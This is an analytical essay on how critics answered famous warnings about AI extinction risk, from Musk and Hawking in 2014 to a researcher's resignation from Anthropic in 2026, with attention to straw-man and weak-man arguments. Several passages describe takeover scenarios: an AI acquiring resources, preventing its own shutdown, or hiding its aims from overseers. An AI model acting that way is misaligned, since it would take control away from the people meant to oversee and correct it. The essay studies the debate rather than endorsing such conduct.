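Critics make the second selection when they choose which statements to answer. A critic who answers a position that the opponent does not hold attacks a straw man. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, the philosophers Talisse and Aikin (2006) proposed a second form of the fallacy. As *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy* (2008) summarises it, a critic can also misrepresent the overall state of a debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent. This is now known as attacking a weak man, a poor argument that someone really made but that the critic treats as the best its side has.

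The Non Sequitur's *The weak man* distinguishes a straw man from a weak man by what the critic implies. In both cases, the critic implies that people give a certain reason for a belief and that they give no other. Both claims are false with a straw man, but only the second is false with a weak man. *Straw man* (Aikin and Casey, 2017) adds a third form, the hollow man, in which the critic answers an argument that nobody in particular has made.

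A critic who responds to Musk's demon remark by writing that he believes in literal demons attacks a straw man. One who quotes the remark correctly, points out that computers are not demons and concludes that AI poses no danger attacks a weak man. One who writes that "some people" think computers will come to hate us, without having anyone in mind, attacks a hollow man.

Hawking's BBC answer is harder to classify. A critic who accurately quotes his words about the end of the human race, but objects that he gave no reason, is attacking a straw man, because Hawking did give one. But the critic may have seen only a headline or short news item that left out the reason. In that case the journalist created the straw man, and the critic's fault was not looking up the interview.

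A weak man is difficult to spot because every sentence in it can be true. Aikin and Casey explain in *Straw Man Arguments* that the fallacy has no logical form of its own and is an argument about other arguments. The false part is what the critic implies about the rest of the debate, and only people who know that debate will notice. The Non Sequitur quotes the point that a critic who uses a weak man "relies on the ignorance of her audience". In 2014 almost everyone was ignorant of the debate about AI, and Field's survey suggests that many AI experts still are. Proponents can mislead their readers in the same way. A writer who answers only the suggestion that we can always pull the plug, and concludes that sceptics have no case, hides Grace's objections from anyone who hasn't read them.

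In *Weak Men Are Superweapons*, a post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander explains how a weak man can hurt people who never held the weak view. He observes that people think about a category through its typical members, so a sparrow seems more of a bird than an ostrich does. Someone whose typical religious believers are the Pope and the Dalai Lama will think better of religion than someone whose typical believers are the inquisitor Torquemada and Fred Phelps of the Westboro Baptist Church, a small group that pickets funerals. A critic who keeps attacking Westboro can move people from the first view to the second without claiming that Westboro is typical. Other believers then have to begin every discussion by explaining that they are not like Westboro. They may also defend Westboro, because they expect the public to judge all believers together.

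Hawking was in a similar position when he answered the teacher on Reddit, because he had to deal with the Terminator before he could make his case. However, Alexander's evidence consists of examples from religion, feminism and antisemitism, and part of his explanation relies on the inoculation effect, which McGuire's results only partly support. The idea about typical members doesn't depend on that effect and is more plausible. But if a bad example dominates people's idea of AI risk, it may have come from films long before Musk's warnings.

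### When it is fair to answer a bad argument

Alexander also describes the opposite problem. In his hypothetical example, members of Westboro keep throwing bricks through an atheist's window. When the atheist complains, other believers object that Westboro is unrepresentative and that talking about it makes religion look bad. This doesn't address the complaint, because the atheist wants the bricks to stop and isn't trying to refute religion.

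A famous person's bad argument about AI can likewise deserve an answer for its own sake. If students believe that computers will turn evil, their teacher should explain what is wrong with that idea, even though Bostrom never held it. And if millions of people have heard Musk compare AI to a demon, a columnist who discusses the comparison is addressing something readers may believe. Replying only to *Superintelligence* would not correct their mistake.

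Whether such a column attacks a weak man depends on its conclusion. Two columns could quote the same remark by Musk and make the same objections to it, yet one might conclude that he gave no good reason to fear AI and the other that there is no good reason to fear AI. Only the second conclusion requires that nobody has a better argument than Musk's, so that columnist has to look for one. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) makes a related point about straw men, which it considers fallacious partly because they attempt to close the argument.

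The defence that the public believes the bad argument also needs evidence, because a remark that thousands of people shared may have persuaded few of them. This defence is weaker for someone who writes about AI regularly. One column about demons corrects a popular error, but a critic who publishes ten and never mentions the argument about goals gives readers the impression that there is nothing else to answer.

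Critics should not always replace a bad argument with the best one available. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, argue that strengthening an opponent's argument can be inappropriate, and call such cases iron man fallacies. Someone who reads all four premises into the demon remark credits Musk with reasoning he did not give at MIT, and protects what he did say from fair criticism. It is better to criticise the remark as it stands and treat Bostrom's argument separately. That was easy to do here because Musk had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter less than three months earlier.

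### A comparison with climate change

Content analyses show what appears in the news but not how it affects people. The evidence about effects is better for climate change, because researchers can compare decades of coverage with decades of opinion polls. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula made this comparison for the United States in *Party Cues in the News* (2021). They found that messages from Democratic politicians were prominent in climate coverage, and that Republican voters tended to become more sceptical after those messages became more common. Their survey experiment also supported the view that Republicans were reacting against Democratic politicians. The timing is weaker evidence than the experiment, since something else could have driven both the coverage and the scepticism, but together they make a stronger case than anything available for AI.

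The comparison with climate change suggests that a prominent messenger can put people off a sound message. Democratic politicians who said that humans were warming the planet were repeating what climate scientists had found. If some people rejected the warnings about AI because of who gave them, they might also have rejected a better argument from the same person. That would support the rival account of the third link, in which audiences judged the speaker and not the quality of the argument.

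The part about party loyalty doesn't apply well to AI. Hawking, Gates and the Musk of 2014 were not party leaders, and no large section of the public defined itself by opposition to physicists. The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found that AI was still not a polarised issue in October 2025. Merkley and Stecula also studied what people believed about the climate, whereas the fourth link concerns whether people examined the scientific argument.

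AI could still become a more partisan issue. In the 27-country sample, Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about harms and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets'. In the United States, right-leaning outlets also tended to write about AI safety in terms of mass harm and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable systems. Musk has become a prominent figure in Republican politics, yet in the Engagious tests, the script that relied on him and two other company heads did better with liberals than with conservatives. If people were simply reacting against the other party's best-known figure, it would have done worse with liberals.

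## Published dismissals from 2014 to 2019

The many published replies to the famous warnings show which statements critics chose to answer. A reply can address the speaker, a weak version of the case, or a premise of the careful argument. Many did more than one of these, and a critic who insulted Musk may still have had a good objection to a premise.

### Replies to the speaker

Less than three weeks after Musk's demon remark, Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist whose company iRobot makes the Roomba, told readers to relax. His article, Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), complained about warnings from "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". He was blunter in July 2017, after Musk told American state governors that AI was the biggest risk to civilisation. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* quotes him as saying that those who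 give such warnings "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". In EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he made the same criticism of Bostrom, Tegmark and the astronomer Martin Rees, and said that none of the people who worry about AI's dangers had ever worked in the field.

Brooks was wrong that the people worried about AI don't work in it. Robert Wiblin, commenting below the interview, listed AI researchers who did worry, including Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Stuart Russell, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind. Slate Star Codex had already published a similar list. But Brooks had a substantive argument that his remark about credentials summarised poorly. When the interviewer asked why it mattered whether the worriers worked in AI, he said that outsiders don't realise how hard it is to get AI to do anything.

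Others also questioned the speakers' credentials. In an essay quoted by The Irish Times (2017), Ryan Calo, an expert on robotics law, wrote that predictions of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people such as "Musk, Hawking and Bostrom who possess no formal training in the field". Ford (2018) wrote in *Architects of Intelligence* that none of the very prominent public figures who had commented were AI experts. Calo's list is relevant to the claim under test because it groups Musk with Bostrom, who had written a book of arguments. Anyone who dismisses speakers for lack of formal training would dismiss Bostrom too, however careful his argument.

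The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, accused the worriers of Luddism, after the workers who smashed mechanised looms in early nineteenth-century England. In December 2015, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, along with campaigners against killer robots and states that had banned red light cameras. The alarmists won with 27% of the public vote. In ITIF (2016), the foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, named Musk and Hawking but said that neither was personally a Luddite, and that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research. He complained that remarks like the one about the demon frighten policymakers and could reduce support for AI. This might be a good reason for Musk to choose his words more carefully, but it has no bearing on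 whether AI is dangerous.

ITIF was less polite after a later television interview, calling Musk "a great promoter of Elon Musk" and arguing that nobody who thinks we may be living in a simulation deserves to be taken seriously about technology. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the award "dumb".

During a livestream on 23 July 2017, a viewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, about Musk's fears about AI. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic and did not understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" (The Next Web, 2017). *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that he also called such people "pretty irresponsible". Musk's reply two days later was no better. He tweeted that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence*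 (2017) described the debate as having "turned personal".

Musk did better against the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in 2018. NYU Stern's *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker Over the Future* quotes Pinker as calling Musk a hypocrite on a podcast and saying he would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious about the threat. Musk replied on Twitter that even Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as the software in a car, and the general AI that worried Musk. Morris (2018) also reported the exchange in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*. Musk's answer was rude but identified a real mistake. Even if Musk had been a hypocrite, his warning could still have been true. Pinker also compared the fears to those about the Y2K bug, a date error that people expected to crash computers on 1 January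 2000. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because programmers had spent years fixing the bug.

In a 2016 article for MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted an anonymous AI researcher who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the article was an ad hominem attack. In a response printed below theirs, Etzioni agreed that people should refrain from such attacks. He said he should not have used the quotation and had apologised to Bostrom, who accepted.

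### Replies to a weak version

In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Amnon Eden accused critics of treating films as if they were the argument. Eden, who worked at the Sapience Project, a London think tank, had spent years studying the singularity, a predicted time when machines or enhanced humans become far more intelligent than people are now. He found that nearly all careful writers on the subject reject the robot uprising in *The Terminator*. They worry about indifference rather than malice, much as hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without intending to. Yet critics "often attack the plot of films", Eden wrote, and some attributed those plots to writers who had disowned them. He thought this delegitimised the debate by making the subject seem unworthy of discussion.

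Several of the replies fit his description. Atkinson (2016), in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future*, wrote of "Skynet"-like machines that decide the world is better off without us. His Fox Business opinion piece, *Stick to cars and rockets, Elon*, compared Musk's warnings to *The Terminator*. Brooks listed films in which computers turn on people, and argued that an AI would need both intent and a deep understanding of humans to be evil towards us. He may be right about evil, but a machine could seek resources without being evil. It would still have to outmanoeuvre people who tried to stop it, so Brooks's point about understanding humans remains relevant.

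Responding to Musk, Zuckerberg said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. This is a straw man, because Musk was asking for regulation, not an end to AI, and was selling cars with self-driving features at the time. Atkinson's attack on Skynet is closer to a hollow man, because he does not say who believes in it.

*Apocalyptomania*, by the University of Notre Dame philosopher Don Howard, best supports the claim that weak warnings led people to dismiss the whole case. Howard was replying to Musk's 2017 speech to the governors, and also named Hawking and Gates. He wrote that the argument "is rarely spelled out in detail." In his own summary of it, AI will soon outstrip human intelligence, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts, and will then decide that humans are pets, or expendable, or a threat to exterminate. This is roughly what someone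 might piece together from Musk's speeches and a few films.

A better account had been easy to find for almost three years. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* for the World Economic Forum in 2014, while Musk and Hawking were in the news. One mistake was to think the case assumes that human-level AI is coming soon or that AI improves exponentially. The other was to think AI will "wake up" and want to kill us, when the concern is that it will use all available resources to pursue its goals. Howard's summary contains both mistakes. He may have started from a poor version of the case because of Musk's speech, but that doesn't explain why he didn't look for a better one.

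Eden's report has limits as evidence. He gave examples but did not count how many critics attacked films and how many attacked arguments. His description is also unfair to some of the replies, such as the one by Brooks, who wrote one paragraph about films and then many about robotics. Eden's think tank wasn't neutral either, since its board included Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford. However, Eden acknowledged that critics had made many valid arguments, and he had co-edited a 2013 book that printed a short rebuttal after each essay.

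### Replies to a premise

Most of the critics had at least one substantive objection, usually to the fourth premise, that a sufficiently capable system could succeed. They thought such systems were impossible or very far off.

Brooks made this case in the most detail. He told EconTalk that people confuse performance with competence. When a person captions a photograph "people playing frisbee in a park", we can assume they also know roughly how big a frisbee is and that nobody eats one. In 2014 Google had an image-labelling system that could write such captions but did not know what a game was. Outsiders who saw the captions assumed the system understood them as a person would. In his Robohub article, Brooks pointed out that a Roomba can find its way around rearranged furniture but doesn't know that houses exist, and that engineers took more than a century after the first winged aircraft to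 land one on a branch, as birds do constantly. He expected AI with intentions of its own to take centuries.

These were good reasons to doubt that superintelligence was close, but not to be confident that it was centuries away. Brooks cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", which would also apply to his own estimate.

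Etzioni tried to settle the question of timing by surveying fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows responded, or 41% of those asked.

| When superintelligence will arrive | Share of the 80 fellows |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

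Etzioni treated any answer over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts thought AI a threat to humanity. But he hadn't asked them whether it was a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was annoyed to be counted as unconcerned. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom had asked leading AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that they would be bad or catastrophic. They added that Etzioni had missed the main argument of *Superintelligence* for why superintelligent AI could do enormous harm, which does not depend on when it arrives.

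Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, also argued that superintelligence was too distant to worry about, comparing it to "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, that when to start worrying depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the problem arrives. He argued that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

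Ng's comparison is still partly right, because work done too early can be wasted. Researchers in 2016 did not know what kind of system a superintelligence would be, whereas astronomers know what an asteroid is. But that is a reason to start with a modest amount of research rather than none. If preparation takes 25 years, even Etzioni's survey is a little worrying, since six of his 80 experts expected superintelligence sooner than that.

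Howard and Pinker both denied that anyone was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Howard argued that companies were developing systems for driving, translation and medical diagnosis because the market wanted specialised tools, and he saw no reason for that to change. Pinker called the concept of AGI "barely coherent" and said that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build it. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, used that last statement as his main example of a clear falsehood in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018). A survey had identified 45 AGI projects, one of them at Harvard, where Pinker taught. DeepMind and OpenAI both said openly that AGI was their aim. Howard's examples of specialised AI included a system that could beat the best players at the board game Go, which he attributed to Microsoft but which DeepMind had built.

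Howard also had better arguments. He observed that experts are bad at forecasting technology, and that a 1937 report for President Roosevelt missed nuclear energy, antibiotics and computers, although the science behind most of them already existed. He also objected to treating extinction as infinitely bad. If it were, even a tiny chance of it would outweigh any benefit, and since any innovation might carry such a chance, we should never invent anything. This objection is sound, but the careful argument doesn't depend on infinite losses. Muehlhauser cited a survey in which AI scientists gave an average probability of 8% to an "existential catastrophe" from human-level AI, a risk large enough to matter even if the loss were finite.

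Fewer critics addressed the premises about goals. Pinker wrote that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, said that AI would not have an instinct for self-preservation unless people built it in. These replies concern the third premise, about resources and shutdown, but that premise doesn't depend on instincts, because, as Russell put it, "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". He gave the same answer to researchers who told him that "we can always just switch it off", and added that a superintelligent system would have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it.

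Brooks thought a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell answered that the program might understand them perfectly well but not count them as problems, because nobody had included them in its goal.

Others expected people to keep control of AI. Atkinson wrote that we would never build human-level machines "unless they are largely safe", which assumes that builders can tell beforehand whether a machine is safe. Pinker relied on the "culture of safety in advanced societies". Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, which is what Pinker wanted them to stop doing. Brooks again made the best version of the argument. He thought that grumpy and disdainful AI systems would come first, then nasty ones, and that people would change course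 long before anyone built an evil superintelligence. This argument could fail if an early system hid its aims, but it is serious, and Russell did not address it in his article.

### Russell and Baum on the critics' motives

Russell said he had read or heard dozens of arguments that "hardly merit refutation" from well-known AI researchers. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another was that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. A third was that no physical quantity, including intelligence, can be infinite, so there is no need to worry about superintelligence.

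Russell suspected that the dismissals came from tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against anything that looks like an attack. This explanation is plausible. His main evidence was a report written by experts. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible", and gave no reasons. Russell was surprised that AI researchers would defend AI by saying that it would never succeed. He slightly overstated the report's position when he described it as a claim that human-level AI is impossible, since the report said "probably" and was discussing robots like those in films.

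His list is not a fair sample either, because he picked the worst arguments he had come across. Readers could conclude from it that critics had nothing better, just as readers of Atkinson could conclude that only believers in Skynet were worried. Russell says in *Human Compatible*, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, that there may be reasonable objections but he has "yet to see" one. Brooks's argument about performance and competence, however, was at least reasonable when he made it.

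Baum also considered a more practical motive, protecting research funding. AI has had several "winters", periods when funding collapsed after grand predictions failed, so researchers have reason to be wary of talk about superintelligence. The computer scientist Peter Bentley wrote in 2018 that large claims bring publicity, investment and regulation, and then disappointment and another winter. Baum worried too that AI companies might one day spread doubt about the dangers of their products to avoid regulation, as the tobacco industry had done for decades.

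Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, from politicised scepticism, which has some other purpose. He judged that much of the scepticism of the time was honest intellectual debate, with only hints of the politicised kind from academics protecting their field, public intellectuals promoting a story about progress, and company leaders. Etzioni's apology was one of his reasons for thinking the debate was still fairly civil. Baum's account is more convincing than Russell's because it doesn't require most critics to share a motive, though Baum admitted he could only infer motives from what people had written.

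Neither man's explanation shows that the critics were wrong, since someone with a selfish motive can still have a good argument. Baum also suggested damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation, and proposed the message "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", though he warned that this could backfire. Much like calling Musk a Luddite, the message addresses the speaker instead of his argument.

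### Grounds that AI progress has overtaken

Howard and Pinker claimed that nobody was trying to build general AI. This was false at the time, and several of the world's largest companies now compete to build it. Howard expected the market to keep favouring specialised tools, but general-purpose models now write software, translate, answer medical questions and prove new theorems. Brooks illustrated what AI lacked with questions such as how big a frisbee is and why a six-month-old can't play with one, and any of these models can answer both. Atkinson found it reassuring that there was little progress "outside of deep learning", but these models are built with deep learning.

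The distance of superintelligence is therefore a much weaker reason for dismissal than it was. The fellows who told Etzioni it was "more than 25 years" away could still be right if it does not arrive by 2041. But nobody should now be as confident as Brooks was with his "few hundred years" or Ng with his comparison to Mars. Etzioni later published a list of warning signs that AGI was approaching, which *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises. They included self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models have since mastered these puzzles, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities.

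Brooks remains sceptical. In *The Myth Buster*, a more recent interview, he says that language models don't know what is true and only "know what words sort of work together". That claim is hard to reconcile with models that write working programs and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. His doubts about robots with human dexterity have held up better.

The replies about goals and control don't depend on dates, and progress in what AI can do has not refuted them. That progress makes the careful argument's fourth premise more plausible, but it doesn't prove the argument, because it leaves open whether AI systems will have dangerous goals and whether people will be able to stop them.

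### Did the famous warnings cause the dismissals?

| Reply | Famous person it answered | Charge against a speaker | Premise it disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2014 | None by name | Not in AI | Goals; capability |
| ITIF and Atkinson, 2015–16 | Musk, Hawking | Encouraging Luddism | Capability |
| Etzioni, 2016 | None; mainly Bostrom | Resembling Trump (withdrawn) | Capability |
| Ng | None by name | None | Capability |
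| Zuckerberg, 2017 | Musk | Irresponsible | None |
| Calo, 2017 | Musk, Hawking | No formal training | Capability |
| Howard, 2017 | Musk, Hawking, Gates | Alarmist | Capability |
| Brooks, 2017–18 | Musk, among others | Not in AI | Capability |
| Pinker, 2018 | Musk | Hypocrite | Capability; drive for power |

Six of the nine replies were to Musk, Hawking or Gates. The critics mostly argued about how powerful AI would become (last column), which was also the main subject of the warnings. Both findings fit the claim that the famous warnings shaped the debate. Only Pinker disputed the premise about resources and shutdown, though LeCun did so elsewhere.

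But these replies are well known largely because they were part of quarrels with famous people, so they naturally name those people. Showing that the warnings caused the dismissals would require knowing how the same critics would have treated the careful argument alone. Etzioni's article comes closest to a test, because he was replying to Bostrom's book, which makes the careful argument. He wrote about the book's surveys instead. Calo and Brooks dismissed Bostrom on the same grounds on which they dismissed Musk. The researchers who told Russell that calculators had not taken over the world made a bad argument that did not depend on a celebrity's warning.

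The debate was also poor before 2014. Eden recalled that critics had dismissed the singularity as speculative or even pseudo-scientific, and that by 2009 his group still could not tell exactly which arguments the critics were attacking. He blamed films and sensational headlines for the later confusion, and named Hawking among the scientists who had called for more research.

There is better evidence that AI researchers disliked Musk as a messenger. Carmichael's *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk* quotes someone who had "never heard anybody have anything good to say" about him. According to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover*, researchers at Google, Facebook and other companies found his warnings irritating. Google's head of AI, John Giannandrea, complained of "unwarranted hype" without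 naming Musk. This irritation could have made researchers less willing to hear the careful argument, but it could equally have come from their confidence that superintelligence was far away.

The publicity also brought money and attention. In January 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Tegmark, for research on keeping AI safe. This is the most direct benefit, because Musk was one of the men who had given the warnings. He also helped found OpenAI, which Axios described as an effort to develop safe AI. By Baum's count, it had $1 billion in pledged funding. However, OpenAI set out to build general AI itself, so people who fear that technology may not consider its founding a benefit.

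Attention to AI risk is harder to trace to the celebrities. In 2014 Muehlhauser wrote that debate about the risk had "begun in earnest" and that resources for studying it were small but growing. In a later survey of machine learning researchers, which Wiblin cited against Brooks, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and only 12% wanted it to give less. The researchers' most common view of Russell's argument was that it identified an important problem, but 63% thought that working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Bostrom's book and the rapid progress of AI could account for much of this interest, even without Musk and Hawking.

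## The warnings of insiders and the dispute of September 2026

Critics of Musk and Hawking often complained that neither man worked in AI. From 2023 that complaint no longer applied to the best-known warnings, which came from people who had built the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist who later won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, resigned from Google that year to talk freely about its dangers. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese article about Hinton, reports that in 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying humanity at about 10%.

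The insiders' message was much the same as Musk's and Hawking's, but they had the credentials that Musk and Hawking lacked. If lack of expertise had been the main obstacle, dismissal should have eased. The comparison is rough, because AI also became far more capable in those years, which would make a warning more believable whoever gave it. Still, a dispute in September 2026 shows in detail how critics treat a warning from people inside the industry.

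### The resignation thread

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

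*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out Coxon's argument more fully. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

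The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, MPR News, 2026). In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo put the total at 169 million views five days after the thread appeared, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts had when he resigned from OpenAI.

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Of the chance that AI would kill all humans, he wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

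Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September and called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god," as the science writer Philip Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), Hinton added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, an important qualification that Ball leaves out. He also said that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. These two remarks are hard to reconcile, since someone who can't estimate a risk has little basis for ruling out a low figure.

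Other researchers backed the warning. Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not dispute Coxon's account either. He said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and called for the industry to slow down. In a blog post he warned that the internet could fall to large numbers of uncontrolled AI agents, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports his view that even an extra year or two for work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. The next day he told a television interviewer that "for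 too long the industry lied" about the risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But Anthropic kept building AI, and paddo observes that Amodei agreed with the man who had resigned and then published a plan to continue.

### Was the insiders' warning any better argued?

Coxon warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". This covers the careful argument's fourth premise, that a sufficiently capable system could succeed, but does not explain why a system would use its power against people. Musk and Hawking had left out the same step in 2014. Two days after Coxon's thread, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon had not made his argument explicit.

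However, much of the thread was testimony about what people in the companies believe and say in private, not an argument about AI. Coxon was well placed to give it, and Hubinger's reply and Amodei's statement support him. Their agreement makes it very likely that the fear is sincere and fairly common in at least one company. It is much weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because colleagues who read the same books and discuss the same worries are not independent witnesses.

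Hinton supplied the missing step later in the month. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes his view that an AI with no bad actor behind it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". He added that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal someone gives them, not to protect people's well-being. This is close to the third premise, that most goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and Fortune put it in a headline. So the central idea of the careful argument still reached the mass media, despite the attention that followed Coxon's thread.

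Some retellings were careless. paddo gave Hubinger's estimate as a risk "this decade", which ends around 2030, but Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. 凤凰网 attributed the estimate to Coxon, so anyone who attacked Coxon for inventing the 10% figure would have been responding to a reporter's error.

### Who Jacob Coxon is

Accounts of Coxon's career conflict, and critics used the less flattering ones against him.

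| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Coxon's first post | Three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Marcus | About three years in total, more than two of them at OpenAI |
| Tenbarge | About six weeks at Anthropic, or at most a few months |
| ABC News | A former safety researcher at both companies |
| Ball | A junior researcher |

Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, repeated the figure of six weeks from a post on X. Marcus wrote that people were spreading lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, possibly taken from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. But Coxon's three years cover both OpenAI and Anthropic. If he spent more than two of them at OpenAI, he was at Anthropic for less than a year, and a stay of a few months would fit his own account. None of these accounts gives the date he joined Anthropic, so the exact length of his stay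 remains unsettled.

How long he worked at Anthropic matters little for his main claim. Someone who had spent only six weeks there would know less about the company, but could still report what people had told him there and at OpenAI. It would be false to suggest that his whole experience of the industry lasted six weeks.

The description in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) is also misleading. Pretraining is the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data, and research on it mainly makes models more capable. Coxon had been helping build the systems he warned about. Marcus thought it absurd to call Coxon an entry-level employee after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Coxon's former colleague Will DePue called him a "normal researcher", according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI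 could kill us* (2026).

The same profile reports that Coxon came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school in Oxford. He is only one reader, but he encountered its careful argument while the famous soundbites were circulating, and it evidently stayed with him.

### "This is not a marketing stunt"

Coxon wrote these words in his thread before anyone accused him of one. He had reason to expect the accusation, because a new argument for dismissing warnings had become prominent, namely that people in the AI industry gain from making their technology sound dangerous.

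The idea predates the fame of today's AI companies. In October 2016 Hawking repeated his warning at the opening of a research centre in Cambridge, and an article in The Conversation responded that visions of doom or immortality were popular in the tech world because they fed egos. It added that talk of an "existential threat" brought researchers "generous funding" and a chance to mix with the tech elite.

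By September 2026 much more money was at stake, as Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Tenbarge called apocalyptic statements a tried and tested way to create market hype and influence regulation. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, similarly argued that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. The charge reached the business press in October, when Fortune published *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* by Serazio (2026), a professor of communication. He argued that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", joking that a technology that could end civilisation can surely manage your work emails.

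If the charge is that insiders don't believe their own warnings, the September case is poor evidence for it. Coxon gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry. Hubinger told potential investors, in effect, that the company had no plan for its product's worst danger. Ball, who has little patience with the warnings, accepted that both men were acting in good faith.

Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", so his charge can hold even if the speakers are sincere, provided the warnings bring in money. Marcus thinks they do, and writes that whenever people in the movement scream that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists put in billions more. The models also kept improving, though, which is a simpler reason for investors to put in more. Serazio's own research gives the charge little support. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI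 and found cheerful themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, with AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. But companies might pitch investors differently.

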